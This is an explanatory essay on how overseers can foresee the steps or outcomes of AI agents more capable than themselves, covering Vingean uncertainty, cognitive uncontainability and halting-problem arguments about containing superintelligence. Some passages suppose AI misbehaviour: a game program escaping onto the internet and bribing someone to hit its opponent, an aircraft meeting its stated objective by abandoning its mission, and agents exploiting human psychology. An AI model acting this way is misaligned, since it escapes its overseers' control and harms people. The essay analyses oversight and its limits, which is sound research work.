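# Capability and Predictability in the Oversight of Highly Competent AI Agents

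## What an overseer can try to foresee

In the oversight of AI agents, predictability is how well the people who authorise a system can tell beforehand what it will do or what will result. Suppose a military commander sends an autonomous aircraft against an enemy that learns. She is responsible for the flight, so she would like to foresee each manoeuvre, but if she can, the enemy may be able to as well and prepare for it. More generally, an agent capable of beating opponents who adapt to it will often act in ways its own overseers did not foresee. Anyone who supervises a system more competent than themselves therefore has to decide what kind of foresight to ask for, and what could substitute for the foresight they go without.

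### Steps, outcomes and three forecasts

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Its overseer is the person or body that authorises it, answers for it and can stop or correct it. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. This rule may involve chance, so the same observation can lead to different actions in different runs. A step is a single action, such as one turn of the aircraft. An outcome is a property of the result that the steps produce together, such as whether the aircraft came back. Somebody has to write a specification, which states exactly what the result or the course of action must satisfy, and a verifier, which can be a person, program or procedure, has to check whether it is met.

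*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes autonomy from intelligence, which people often conflate. It defines autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence as its ability to work out the best course of action. It adds that systems do not become more autonomous on their own as they grow more intelligent, because people choose whether to give them latitude. The distinction matters for foresight because a system with latitude chooses steps that its overseer would otherwise set. An unintelligent system with wide latitude might therefore surprise its overseer more often than a highly intelligent one permitted only one action in each situation.

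Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, has warned that AI capable of genuine reasoning will be much less predictable, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. The warning could apply to any of three kinds of forecast, which differ greatly in difficulty. A spectator watching a chess grandmaster play a beginner could try to predict the grandmaster's next move, every move by both sides until the end of the game, or just the winner. If he can predict each move correctly half the time, his chance of getting forty in a row right is one half to the fortieth power, slightly less than one in a trillion. But he can predict the winner before the game starts with hardly any risk of being wrong.

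Step-level prediction means forecasting the particular actions an agent will take, such as its next move in a game or every move of the game. Outcome-level prediction means forecasting whether the result will have a stated property, such as a win for a particular player, without forecasting the actions.

Outcomes can be harder to predict than the steps that lead to them. In a chess game between two equal grandmasters, the winner is hard to predict, but when a player in check has only one legal reply, the next move is entirely predictable. The claim that outcomes are easier to predict than steps when one side is much stronger is therefore substantive and does not follow from the definitions. Being unsure of a more capable agent's actions while being fairly sure of their result is called Vingean uncertainty.

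### Predictable to whom

An agent's predictability depends on the knowledge, time and computing power of whoever is predicting it. Spazian and colleagues make a similar point about weapons. They argue that predictability is not static or universally measurable, because how well operators can anticipate a system depends on their ability to understand it and on the environment around it. Zhou, Casares and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of predictability in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An earlier version of the paper, from 2023, explains that some phenomena look unpredictable until people find a pattern through a new method or more thought.

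Princeton University's *Limits to prediction* explains that tiny differences in the weather's starting conditions grow with time, so any fixed limit on the resolution of measurements limits the accuracy of a forecast, and more so the further ahead it looks. If errors doubled every day, forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy would require measurements about a thousand times finer.

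The commander and her enemy likewise make predictions from different information. She may have the aircraft's software, its orders and the seed of its random numbers, while he has only his radar observations. She may therefore be able to predict a manoeuvre that he can't, but she keeps that advantage only as long as he lacks the information she relies on.

Predictability is distinct from three related properties, one of which is determinism. In 1820 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace expressed determinism through an imagined intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore work out the whole future. No finite agent inside the world can do this. For such agents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". Suppose a program starts from a given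 number, scrambles it by a fixed rule a trillion times and prints a 0 or a 1. The program involves no chance, so every run from the same number prints the same digit. Yet if the rule allows no shortcut, nobody can know the digit without carrying out the trillion steps, which means running the program rather than predicting its output. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that a predictor free to use any computable function could in principle anticipate a deterministic system perfectly, but that finding the function would be intractable in practice.

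Reliability is a rate of success over many trials. No one can predict single tosses of a fair coin correctly more than half the time, but over 10,000 tosses the share of heads will fall between 49 and 51 per cent about nineteen times in twenty. So we can depend on the average without being able to predict the next toss. Conversely, a system that fails every time is completely unreliable but perfectly predictable.

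Explainability concerns the reasons for a system's behavior. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, separates the demand that a military AI system do what people expect from the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. A system could meet the first demand without the second. For example, if a neural network that reads X-ray images erred only on blurred ones, a clinic could predict very well when to trust it, even if no one could say what the network's millions of internal numbers stand for. Holm (2019), in *In Defense of the Black Box*, asks what use an answer is when the reason for it is unclear. It may be very useful to an overseer who only needs to know when the answers will be right.

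Zhou and colleagues describe the opposite, less obvious case, in which a classifier has to route consumer complaints to one of five departments and sends every complaint to the fourth. Its behaviour is easy to explain and certain in advance, and it is right about 15 per cent of the time. To predict which complaints it will route correctly, however, a forecaster would have to learn which complaints belong to the fourth department, which is the problem the classifier fails to solve.

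### Surprise in bits

A number helps in comparing forecasts. The surprise of an event is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to it beforehand:

surprise = −log₂ p

Surprise is measured in bits. An event that the forecaster was certain would happen carries zero bits, and one that he gave even odds carries one bit. In chess, White has twenty legal first moves. A forecaster who knows the rules but nothing about the player assigns each move a probability of 1/20, so any of them carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Another forecaster, who knows that this player opens by moving her king's pawn two squares in half of her games, is surprised by only one bit when she does it again. The surprise differs for the same move because prediction is relative to what the forecaster knows.

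Surprises along a course of play add up, provided each probability takes account of the moves already made. Forty moves at 4.3 bits apiece come to about 173 bits. If the same forecaster had given the grandmaster a 99 per cent chance of beating the beginner, the win carries a little over a hundredth of a bit. A game can therefore be enormously surprising in its steps and hardly at all in its result. (Had the beginner won, the surprise would have been 6.6 bits.)

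No forecaster can remove all surprise. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads with a probability of 0.7. Even someone who knows the bias exactly will average about 0.88 bits of surprise per toss. Statisticians call this irreducible part aleatoric uncertainty, and they call the part that better information or methods could remove epistemic uncertainty. When an overseer fails to foresee an agent's step, further study can help only with the epistemic part.

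Bits measure only how unexpected an event was to somebody, so a highly surprising step may be harmless, and an overseer may foresee a disastrous one.

### Forecasting success instead of behaviour

Zhou and colleagues turn these ideas into a general account of what people should try to predict about AI. Their targets are validity indicators, which are measurable outcomes such as correctness, safety, fairness, energy consumption or a game score. A base system performs the task, and a separate predictor, which they call an assessor or the "alt" system, estimates how likely the base system is to succeed on a particular occasion. The assessor does not forecast what the base system will do. For example, given a journey, a car and a passenger, it returns a probability of safe arrival without predicting which turns the car will take.

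Unpredictability, on this account, is the best score that any predictor within a given budget could reach. In symbols:

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

V is the validity indicator and v is its observed value. The letters i, s and u stand for the task instance, the system and the user, and p̂ is an assessor's forecast. S is a penalty that is smallest on average when the forecast probabilities match the true ones. One such penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). E averages the penalty over the cases the system will meet. F_b is the set of all predictors allowed by a budget b, which may limit data, computing power or the number of features a predictor can use. The same system can become more or less unpredictable when the budget changes.

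Their running example has six imaginary driving systems, A to F. All six have the same average performance, 62.5 per cent, over roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are, but they fail under different conditions. You can predict A's success quite well from how winding the road is, and B's from how foggy it is. Predicting C's and D's success requires both features. For E and F, no simple formula using the two features works, and there may be no pattern to find.

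If each journey either succeeds or fails, a forecaster who always gives a 62.5 per cent chance of success gets an average Brier score of 0.234 for each of the six cars. If he can look at one feature, his score improves markedly for A and B. With a second feature, it improves for C and D too, but E and F remain hard to predict. An overseer can therefore keep car A off winding roads and trust it elsewhere. She knows that more than a third of car E's journeys will fail, but she can do little about it except stop using the car.

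Zhou and colleagues would forecast the car's success rather than its driving. They hold that anticipating every step of a general-purpose system is impractical and might even be undesirable, since people also want from AI what they could not produce themselves. They write that we do not need to predict all of the car's individual actions, and "in fact we cannot". Nobody can forecast how other vehicles and pedestrians will move, the car's actions depend closely on theirs, and the system may have randomness of its own. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write out a whole journey in advance, but a much weaker reason to doubt that someone with the car's software and sensor readings could name its next action. By their definition, "cannot" has to mean cannot on some budget. Whether predicting each step would be undesirable depends on the job. Novelty is welcome in the text of a wedding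 invitation, one of their examples, but probably has little value in braking.

They add that success is an easier target because the forecaster can choose more predictable indicators of it. That is true, but an overseer could then choose an indicator because she can forecast it rather than because it captures what she is accountable for.

Zhou and colleagues tested an assessor of this kind on four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, using the task of reformatting untidy data. A small statistical model estimated the chance of a correct answer before the language model ran, and the experimenters rejected every case with an estimated chance below 1 per cent. This avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost 1.5 per cent of the correct answers, raising accuracy from 55.2 per cent on all cases to 69.2 per cent on those that remained. In more recent work, *General Scales Unlock AI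 Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues extend the method to kinds of task that are new to a model. They draw up an "ability profile" for each model and use it to predict performance, as Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes.

A system can be predictable and still be bad, like the machine that always fails, and a system that performs better may be harder to predict. *Predictable artificial intelligence* describes a competition that set AI agents navigation tasks modelled on animal experiments. An entrant called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable, so an overseer might reasonably prefer Juohmaru. An assessor gives only a probability, such as a 97 per cent chance that car A will arrive safely on a straight road. An outcome-level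 guarantee would be a proof, or an assurance with a stated bound on its error, that the car arrives safely whatever permitted turns it takes, as long as stated assumptions hold.

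## Vingean uncertainty, or knowing the result but not the moves

The idea that people can be surer of a cleverer agent's result than of its actions grew out of a problem in writing fiction. In the early 1960s, the American science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, then a teenager, planned a story about a man whose intelligence a machine had amplified. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that the plot also included experiments on chimpanzees, and that his younger sister found everything except the chimpanzee dull. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first and left the "important" one, with a human hero, for later. The chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in the March 1966 issue of *Analog* magazine, according to *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (Vinge, 1993).

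Vinge never wrote the important story. In a passage reprinted in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, he recalls that when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them only as children, in disguise or senile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, later turned this into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. He allows that an author can cheat a little, for example by choosing only puzzles the character can solve, or by decreeing that a promising idea works. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Extra time can therefore make up for some of the missing intelligence, though Niven still found superhumanly intelligent characters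 very hard to write.

Yudkowsky moved the problem from fiction to forecasting in two blog posts from October 2008. "Expected Creative Surprises", which *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* dates to 24 October, contrasts the unpredictability of an intelligent opponent with that of random noise. The other post, *Belief in Intelligence*, examines what it means to believe that a player is strong when you can't predict the player's moves.

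Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many on AI safety, later gave these ideas their present names. Its *Vinge's Principle* holds that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. People who write a program to play better than they do must therefore give up predicting its moves, at least without a machine's help. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) tries to establish unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for the state of mind of someone who expects a result but cannot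 foresee the moves that will produce it.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose an amateur is playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves he writes down how likely he thinks each legal move is. If there are 20 legal moves and he has no idea which it will choose, he can give each of them 5 per cent. This forecast is well calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves will be played, so the moves he calls 5 per cent likely are played 5 per cent of the time. But it does not help him anticipate which move Deep Blue will make.

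Arbital then introduces an imaginary second program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities the amateur would assign to Deep Blue's moves in that position. The amateur's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. The chances of winning below are invented but reasonable for an amateur to hold.

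| The amateur's forecast | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each of the 20 moves | 5% | 5% |
| Surprise at whichever move occurs | 4.3 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Chance that the program wins the game | 99% | 1% |
| Surprise if the program wins | 0.01 bits | 6.6 bits |

If the amateur assigns 5 per cent to every move, RandomBlue picks legal moves at random and will soon give away its queen. Better forecasts would make it a better player, but it would still usually be weaker than the amateur, because he always plays the best move he can see and RandomBlue plays that move only some of the time.

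The amateur's beliefs about the moves seem to conflict with his beliefs about the result. The moves of a chess game determine who wins it, so he could calculate a program's chance of winning from his forecasts of the moves. He would multiply his probabilities for the successive moves to get the probability of each possible game, then add up the probabilities of the games the program wins. His forecasts of the moves are the same for both programs, and so are his own replies. The calculation would therefore give both programs the same chance of winning, yet he expects one to win and the other to lose.

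He can believe both only because he can't do the calculation. With 20 choices at each of 40 turns, there are about 10⁵² possible sequences of the program's moves, not counting his replies. His 99 per cent estimate comes from what he knows about how Deep Blue chooses, and he can't turn that knowledge into forecasts of particular moves. In Arbital's terms, he lacks logical omniscience, the ability to know every consequence of what one already believes.

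In a smaller case, the difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue comes from a calculation that the amateur hasn't done. Suppose that only one of the 20 moves wins, through a long forced sequence, and the other 19 lose. The rules of chess determine which move wins, but the amateur hasn't worked it out, so he gives each move 5 per cent. If he is 99 per cent sure that Deep Blue has worked it out, he gives Deep Blue a 99 per cent chance of winning and RandomBlue a 5 per cent chance. If he then studies the position overnight and finds the winning move, his forecast that Deep Blue will play it rises from 5 to 99 per cent, while his forecast that Deep Blue will win stays at 99 per cent. If RandomBlue drew its move from this improved forecast, it would also win 99 times in 100.

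### What a surprising move suggests

The amateur should also draw opposite conclusions when the programs surprise him. Suppose that in some position Deep Blue could sacrifice its queen, and he thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that the sacrifice is sound. He believes that Deep Blue will certainly play it if it is sound, and will play it by mistake one time in a thousand if it isn't. He therefore expects to see the sacrifice with a probability of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent. If Deep Blue does play it, the chance that it is sound becomes

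P(sound | Deep Blue plays it) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.95

RandomBlue also plays the sacrifice 2.1 per cent of the time, because it copies his forecast. But it does so whether the sacrifice is sound or not, so after seeing the move he should still put the chance that it is sound at 2 per cent. The move surprises him by about 5.6 bits whichever program plays it. If Deep Blue played it, he should now expect to lose sooner than he had thought, and if RandomBlue played it, he should expect to win sooner.

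Arbital explains the difference by noting that Deep Blue estimates the value of each possible move and plays the one with the highest estimate. If it passes over the move that the amateur thought best, either that move is worse than he thought or the chosen one is better. If it plays a move that he rated near the bottom, he more likely underrated that one move than overrated all the others. He also learns something about the moves Deep Blue did not make, since a pawn that looks free is probably a trap if Deep Blue ignores it.

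How much he should revise his opinion depends on how rarely the player errs. If Deep Blue made this kind of mistake one time in a hundred, the same calculation would give the sacrifice a 67 per cent chance of being sound. For a club player who blunders this way one time in twenty, the chance would be 29 per cent. An overseer who sees a strange action can't tell from its strangeness alone whether to be impressed or alarmed. She also needs an estimate of the agent's competence, which she may have to base on its behaviour on other occasions.

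### What it means to believe that a player is stronger

If such beliefs don't help anyone predict moves, they might seem to have no content. Yudkowsky illustrates this problem in *Belief in Intelligence* by imagining a game between Kasparov and "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for the world title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict a move by either player, he would look for the best move he could find, so his prediction would be the same for both. What does he expect to see, then, if he believes that Kasparov is the better player?

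He expects the final position to be a win for Kasparov, counting resignation as a loss for whoever resigns. The more probability he puts on such endings, rather than on draws or wins for Mr. G, the better a player he thinks Kasparov is. The forecast covers an enormous number of endings and so gives little information about where the pieces will stand, but a great many other possible endings would contradict it.

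This belief can be tested without predicting any moves. Suppose one spectator thinks Kasparov is stronger and gives him a 60 per cent chance of winning each game, a 30 per cent chance of drawing and a 10 per cent chance of losing. Another thinks the players are equal and puts the chances at 30 per cent for a win, 40 for a draw and 30 for a loss. If Kasparov wins six games out of ten, draws three and loses one, those results are nine times as probable on the first spectator's view as on the second's. If he wins three, draws four and loses three, they are about a tenth as probable on the first view as on the second.

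### When to expect the result

Yudkowsky's other example in the post is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any given junction, but he is confident they will arrive, and would be equally confident if they had set out from another part of the city. To be confident of this, he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets.

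Readers of the post replied that there is nothing remarkable in this. One pointed out that everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole, even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers. Another answered that you can work out where the ball will finish from the odds of each bounce, but you can't work out that Kasparov will win from the odds on each of his moves unless you also know that he is trying to. RandomBlue and Deep Blue differ in the same way.

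A third reader compared the driver and Kasparov to a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He was right that an uncertain path to a predictable result is common and needs no great intelligence, but the reasons for the uncertainty differ. Somebody who knew the weather and the number of people could predict when the heating would come on, and a passenger with a good map could guess most of the driver's turns. Only the amateur's uncertainty comes from the agent's greater skill, since he can see the whole chessboard and still can't predict Deep Blue's moves.

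Confidence in the result of a stronger agent's play thus rests on three conditions: the observer knows the agent's objective, the agent is competent in the domain, and the domain is rich enough to allow better play than the observer's. That confidence weakens if any of the three is missing.

Suppose Kasparov is playing a child whom he wants to encourage. He is as skilful as ever, but he may well lose on purpose, and a spectator who doesn't know this will confidently predict the wrong result. An observer can still make some predictions when the goal is unknown. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. An observer can also infer a goal if one short description covers all the results of an agent's past actions. This inference can go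 wrong when several goals would have produced the same record. A driver who has taken you to the airport ten times may have been doing what you wanted, or he may work there, and you would find out which only when you asked for the railway station.

Competence in one domain might not carry over to another. The friend who drives reliably at home might get lost abroad, and Deep Blue could not drive at all. Competence is also relative to the opposition. Deep Blue lost its 1996 match against Kasparov 4–2, according to a reader's correction to Arbital's *Deep Blue*, and *Chess and Informatics* gives the score of the 1997 rematch, which Deep Blue won, as only 3.5–2.5. Its programmers knew its goal and could not foresee its moves, but they had no good grounds for being 99 per cent sure of the result. Even a large advantage in skill does not guarantee a win, since strong players have lost to opponents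 who found an unexpected exploit.

Noughts and crosses shows why the expectation that the more intelligent player will win depends on a rich domain. A careful adult can play the game perfectly, so no opponent, however intelligent, can do better than draw against her. She can predict that her opponent will avoid every losing move, although she may not know which of several equally good moves it will pick.

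*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and its known workings do not let us easily rule out particular events or achievements. Chess as an abstract game meets only the first condition, which is enough for Vingean uncertainty about moves. The game is too large to search fully, but we can be certain that a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one.

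Players of a real game can do things that the abstract game leaves out. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes "logical" chess, in which the universe has shrunk to the board and two players, from chess in the real world, where one player can bribe or drug the other or rearrange the pieces while he isn't looking. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that an overseer who calls a domain simple is assuming that the agent can act only through the channels she has in mind. Whether she is right depends on the equipment and its surroundings as well as on the rules of the game.

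### Strategies the observer would not think of

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot effectively imagine or search through its options there, so it can do things they didn't think of. The article also says that superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability, because of Vinge's Principle.

An AI that surprises people isn't necessarily more competent than they are. Arbital points out that an AI might search a part of the possibilities that people find hard to handle, while being less competent than they are overall. Arbital suggests reading most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things this way. *Rich domain* mentions one in which an evolutionary algorithm, a procedure that improves designs by varying them and keeping the better ones, used transistors to form a radio while producing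 a clock circuit. The algorithm understood nothing about electronics, but it tried arrangements that an engineer would have had no reason to consider, and one of them worked.

An agent of this kind can leave its overseer unable to foresee either its steps or, unless it has a good record at the task, its results. She would be wrong to treat its surprises as signs of hidden skill, as if she were reading RandomBlue's moves as Deep Blue's.

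Strong cognitive uncontainability is more demanding. An agent has it in a domain when it can use facts people don't know to form strategies that people wouldn't recognise as successful even if the strategies were described to them beforehand. Arbital's example is a person of the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. She could see why bringing cold water from the river would help, but she wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner. *Strong uncontainability* explains that even with the exact blueprint, she would need to learn how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor before she had any reason to expect it to work.

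The distinction matters when someone reviews an agent's plans before it acts. If the agent is uncontainable only in the ordinary sense, a reviewer who would never have thought of its plan may still be able to judge the plan once she sees it. If the agent is strongly uncontainable, she would also need the background facts and some way to check them.

Whether people should expect to meet such agents depends on the domain. *Strong uncontainability* argues that there are probably undiscovered ways to exploit human psychology, because it is complicated and poorly understood, and the ways already found have often been surprising. It also argues that people in the twentieth century could do things that people in the tenth could not have recognised as solutions, even though their brains were of the same kind, and that it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the true laws of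 nature. The second argument is better evidence that new knowledge makes agents uncontainable than that raw intelligence does. It also leaves room for a remedy, because people can learn new knowledge, such as how an air conditioner works. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a machine could have methods that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them at work.

We seem to understand some domains, though, well enough to know limits on what any agent can do in them. Chemists know their subject precisely enough for us to believe that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The apparent absence of other civilisations in the sky is weaker evidence that even the most capable agents can't travel faster than light, since that absence would be harder to explain if they could. No agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain, because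 none can be in abstract noughts and crosses.

### When confidence is reassuring

Deep Blue's opponent can be confident that the program will reach its goal, but this doesn't reassure him, because the goal is to beat him. An overseer is in a better position only if she accepts the agent's objective.

That is easy to arrange in chess, where the rules define winning, but much harder for the commander and her aircraft. Suppose her stated objective is for it to return undamaged. A highly competent aircraft could achieve this every time by turning back at the first sign of the enemy. She would have correctly predicted that it would achieve its objective, but the mission would fail.

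Suppose more generally that she is 80 per cent sure the agent has the objective she intended, and any other objective would lead to a bad result if achieved. If the agent achieves its objective 95 per cent of the time, she has a 76 per cent chance of getting what she intended and a 19 per cent chance of a bad result from the agent's success. With a better agent that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, these figures rise to about 79.9 and 20 per cent. Greater competence can never raise her chance of getting what she intended above 80 per cent, and it makes harmful successes slightly more likely. To raise it further, she has to become surer of the agent's objective. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from an institute that studies the safety of advanced AI, expects that aligning smarter-than-human systems with beneficial values will take significant effort. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection*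 describes an agent in a position similar to the commander's, which has to approve another agent's design without knowing exactly what that agent will do.

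## Whether a stronger agent's actions can be predicted at all

An amateur who can't foresee Deep Blue's moves might only lack time or training. Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim: no person could ever predict all the actions of a system smarter than people, even knowing its final goals. Yampolskiy's proof takes one paragraph and rests on three premises:

1. Whoever can predict every decision of an agent can make the same decisions.
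2. Whoever can make the same decisions is as capable as the agent.
3. A superintelligence is by definition more capable than any person.

This generalizes Arbital's argument about Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict every decision of a superintelligence would be as capable as it is, which the definition of superintelligence rules out. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on what "every", "can" and "person" mean. Yampolskiy includes one of these qualifications in the title of the 2020 journal version, which refers to the impossibility of accurately predicting "all" actions of a smarter agent.

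### An overseer with a copy

Suppose the amateur now oversees a chess program much stronger than he is and owns an exact copy of it. The program is deterministic, so it always plays the same move after the same sequence of moves. Before a match, he runs the copy from the starting position and writes down its move. The program, playing White, then opens with that move. He has exactly predicted an action of a more capable agent, and he can do the same for any position he enters into the copy.

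He could also play those moves himself, but this does not make him as capable as the program, since he would lose without the copy. The man and the copy together are as capable as the program, which is consistent with the definition of superintelligence because the definition compares the machine with people who don't own a copy of it.

Without a copy, he could work through the program's instructions by hand. If the program performs a billion operations per move and he performs one per second, each move will take him about 32 years. He will arrive at the program's move, but he couldn't do so in a game with a clock. Speed is part of capability, so if "can make the same decisions" allows him unlimited time, making them doesn't show that he is as capable.

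Most forecasters have neither a copy of the program nor 32 years to spend on a prediction, and they predict only the easy decisions. A good club player might predict nine in ten of the program's moves, because many are recaptures or forced replies. If he played the moves he predicted, about four in a forty-move game would differ from the program's, which could easily be enough to lose. He can therefore predict most of a stronger player's moves without being as strong.

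The proof thus rules out complete and exact prediction by unaided people working at a comparable pace. Yampolskiy concedes that statistical predictions can still be better than random, though he expects them to work less well for very capable systems in unfamiliar domains. He also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, though he allows that AI could be made safer. The conclusion about complete safety needs a further premise, that an overseer can be certain an agent is safe only if he can predict its every action, and the proof includes no argument for this premise.

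If the copy sacrifices its queen, the overseer knows that the program will too, but he doesn't know why the sacrifice works or whether it would still work with one pawn on a different square. He can move the pawn and run the copy again, but he will only learn what the program would do in that position. He still won't have a rule for predicting its moves without running the copy.

His forecast also stops at the opponent's first reply. Suppose the opponent always has 20 legal replies and the copy takes one second per position. To know the program's second move for every possible reply, he must run the copy on 20 positions. For the sixth move there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, which take 37 days. For the eleventh there are about 10¹³, which take more than 300,000 years. He could skip the replies he thinks unlikely, but the opponent might choose one of them. If he also had an exact copy of the opponent,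 and it were deterministic too, he could play out the whole game in advance.

Someone trying to predict a program's moves in a match could wait for each of the opponent's replies and then run a copy of the program, but on an identical computer the copy would finish no earlier than the program itself. An agent that trades shares or flies an aircraft presents the same problem, with markets or weather in place of the opponent's replies.

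### Checking every program

An overseer who runs a copy also learns nothing final until the copy finishes. If it has calculated for an hour without producing a move, it may be about to produce one, or it may run forever. Deciding whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure solves it.

Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program will stop or run forever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that lists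 whether each book will have a sequel, where one author looks up his own entry and does the opposite.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to every property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide correctly for all programs whether they have such a property. Whether an agent ever acts outside a permitted set is a property of this kind.

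Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting problem to safety. They imagine a procedure that decides whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans. They then construct a program that runs a harmless program and, only if that program stops, carries out a harmful action. A procedure that could always recognise harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

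To extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, may receive any input from the world, and has at least one harmful action available. They conclude that no algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem, which is to let the machine run if it is harmless and stop it otherwise. They allow that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, but never zero. In their 2016 preprint, they made no such concession and called containment impossible, which they changed to "total containment" in the published version.

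### Checking one program

The theorem shows that no single method works for every program, but an overseer may still be able to check the particular program they want to use. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anybody who reads it can predict what it will do. The response also points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

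In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about calculators. No method can determine for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, but this has hardly kept anyone from building reliable calculators.

Alfonseca and colleagues' illustration has since become a good example of the difference. A busy beaver is a program that starts on a blank tape, eventually stops, and writes at least as many symbols as any other program of its size that stops. In 2021 nobody had established which five-state program was the busy beaver, because about 40 candidates seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge set out to answer the related question of how long a five-state program can run before it stops.

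Members of the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, wrote "deciders". *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes these as programs that output HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Each detects one type of endless behaviour. In July 2024, after two years of work, the collaboration completed a proof in Coq, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports that the proof settles whether each of the 181,385,789 programs on the collaboration's list halts, and that the longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. The halting problem remains unsolvable in general, but the proof solves it for every five-state program that starts on a blank tape.

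These programs are tiny, and larger ones take more effort to decide. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that the busy beaver problem may be decidable for any given number of states, but the method must grow more complex without limit as that number increases. Also, for any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some programs never stop but cannot be proved from those axioms to run forever. A checker that never gives a wrong answer must therefore be able to answer "unknown", as the deciders do.

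An overseer can refuse to run any program that gets that answer. He will reject some harmless programs, but he never has to solve the halting problem. A designer who knows this rule will write programs that the checker can handle. Engineers who verify software already work this way with restricted classes of programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, so even a very capable AI could be built without running arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can in principle execute any program, but has reasons for choosing which ones to run. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the theorem does not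 apply to such restricted systems, but they think high intelligence plausibly includes the ability to simulate any program, and they put the burden of showing otherwise on the developer. That seems right, though whether a highly intelligent system can lack this ability is then an engineering question, which the theorem doesn't settle.

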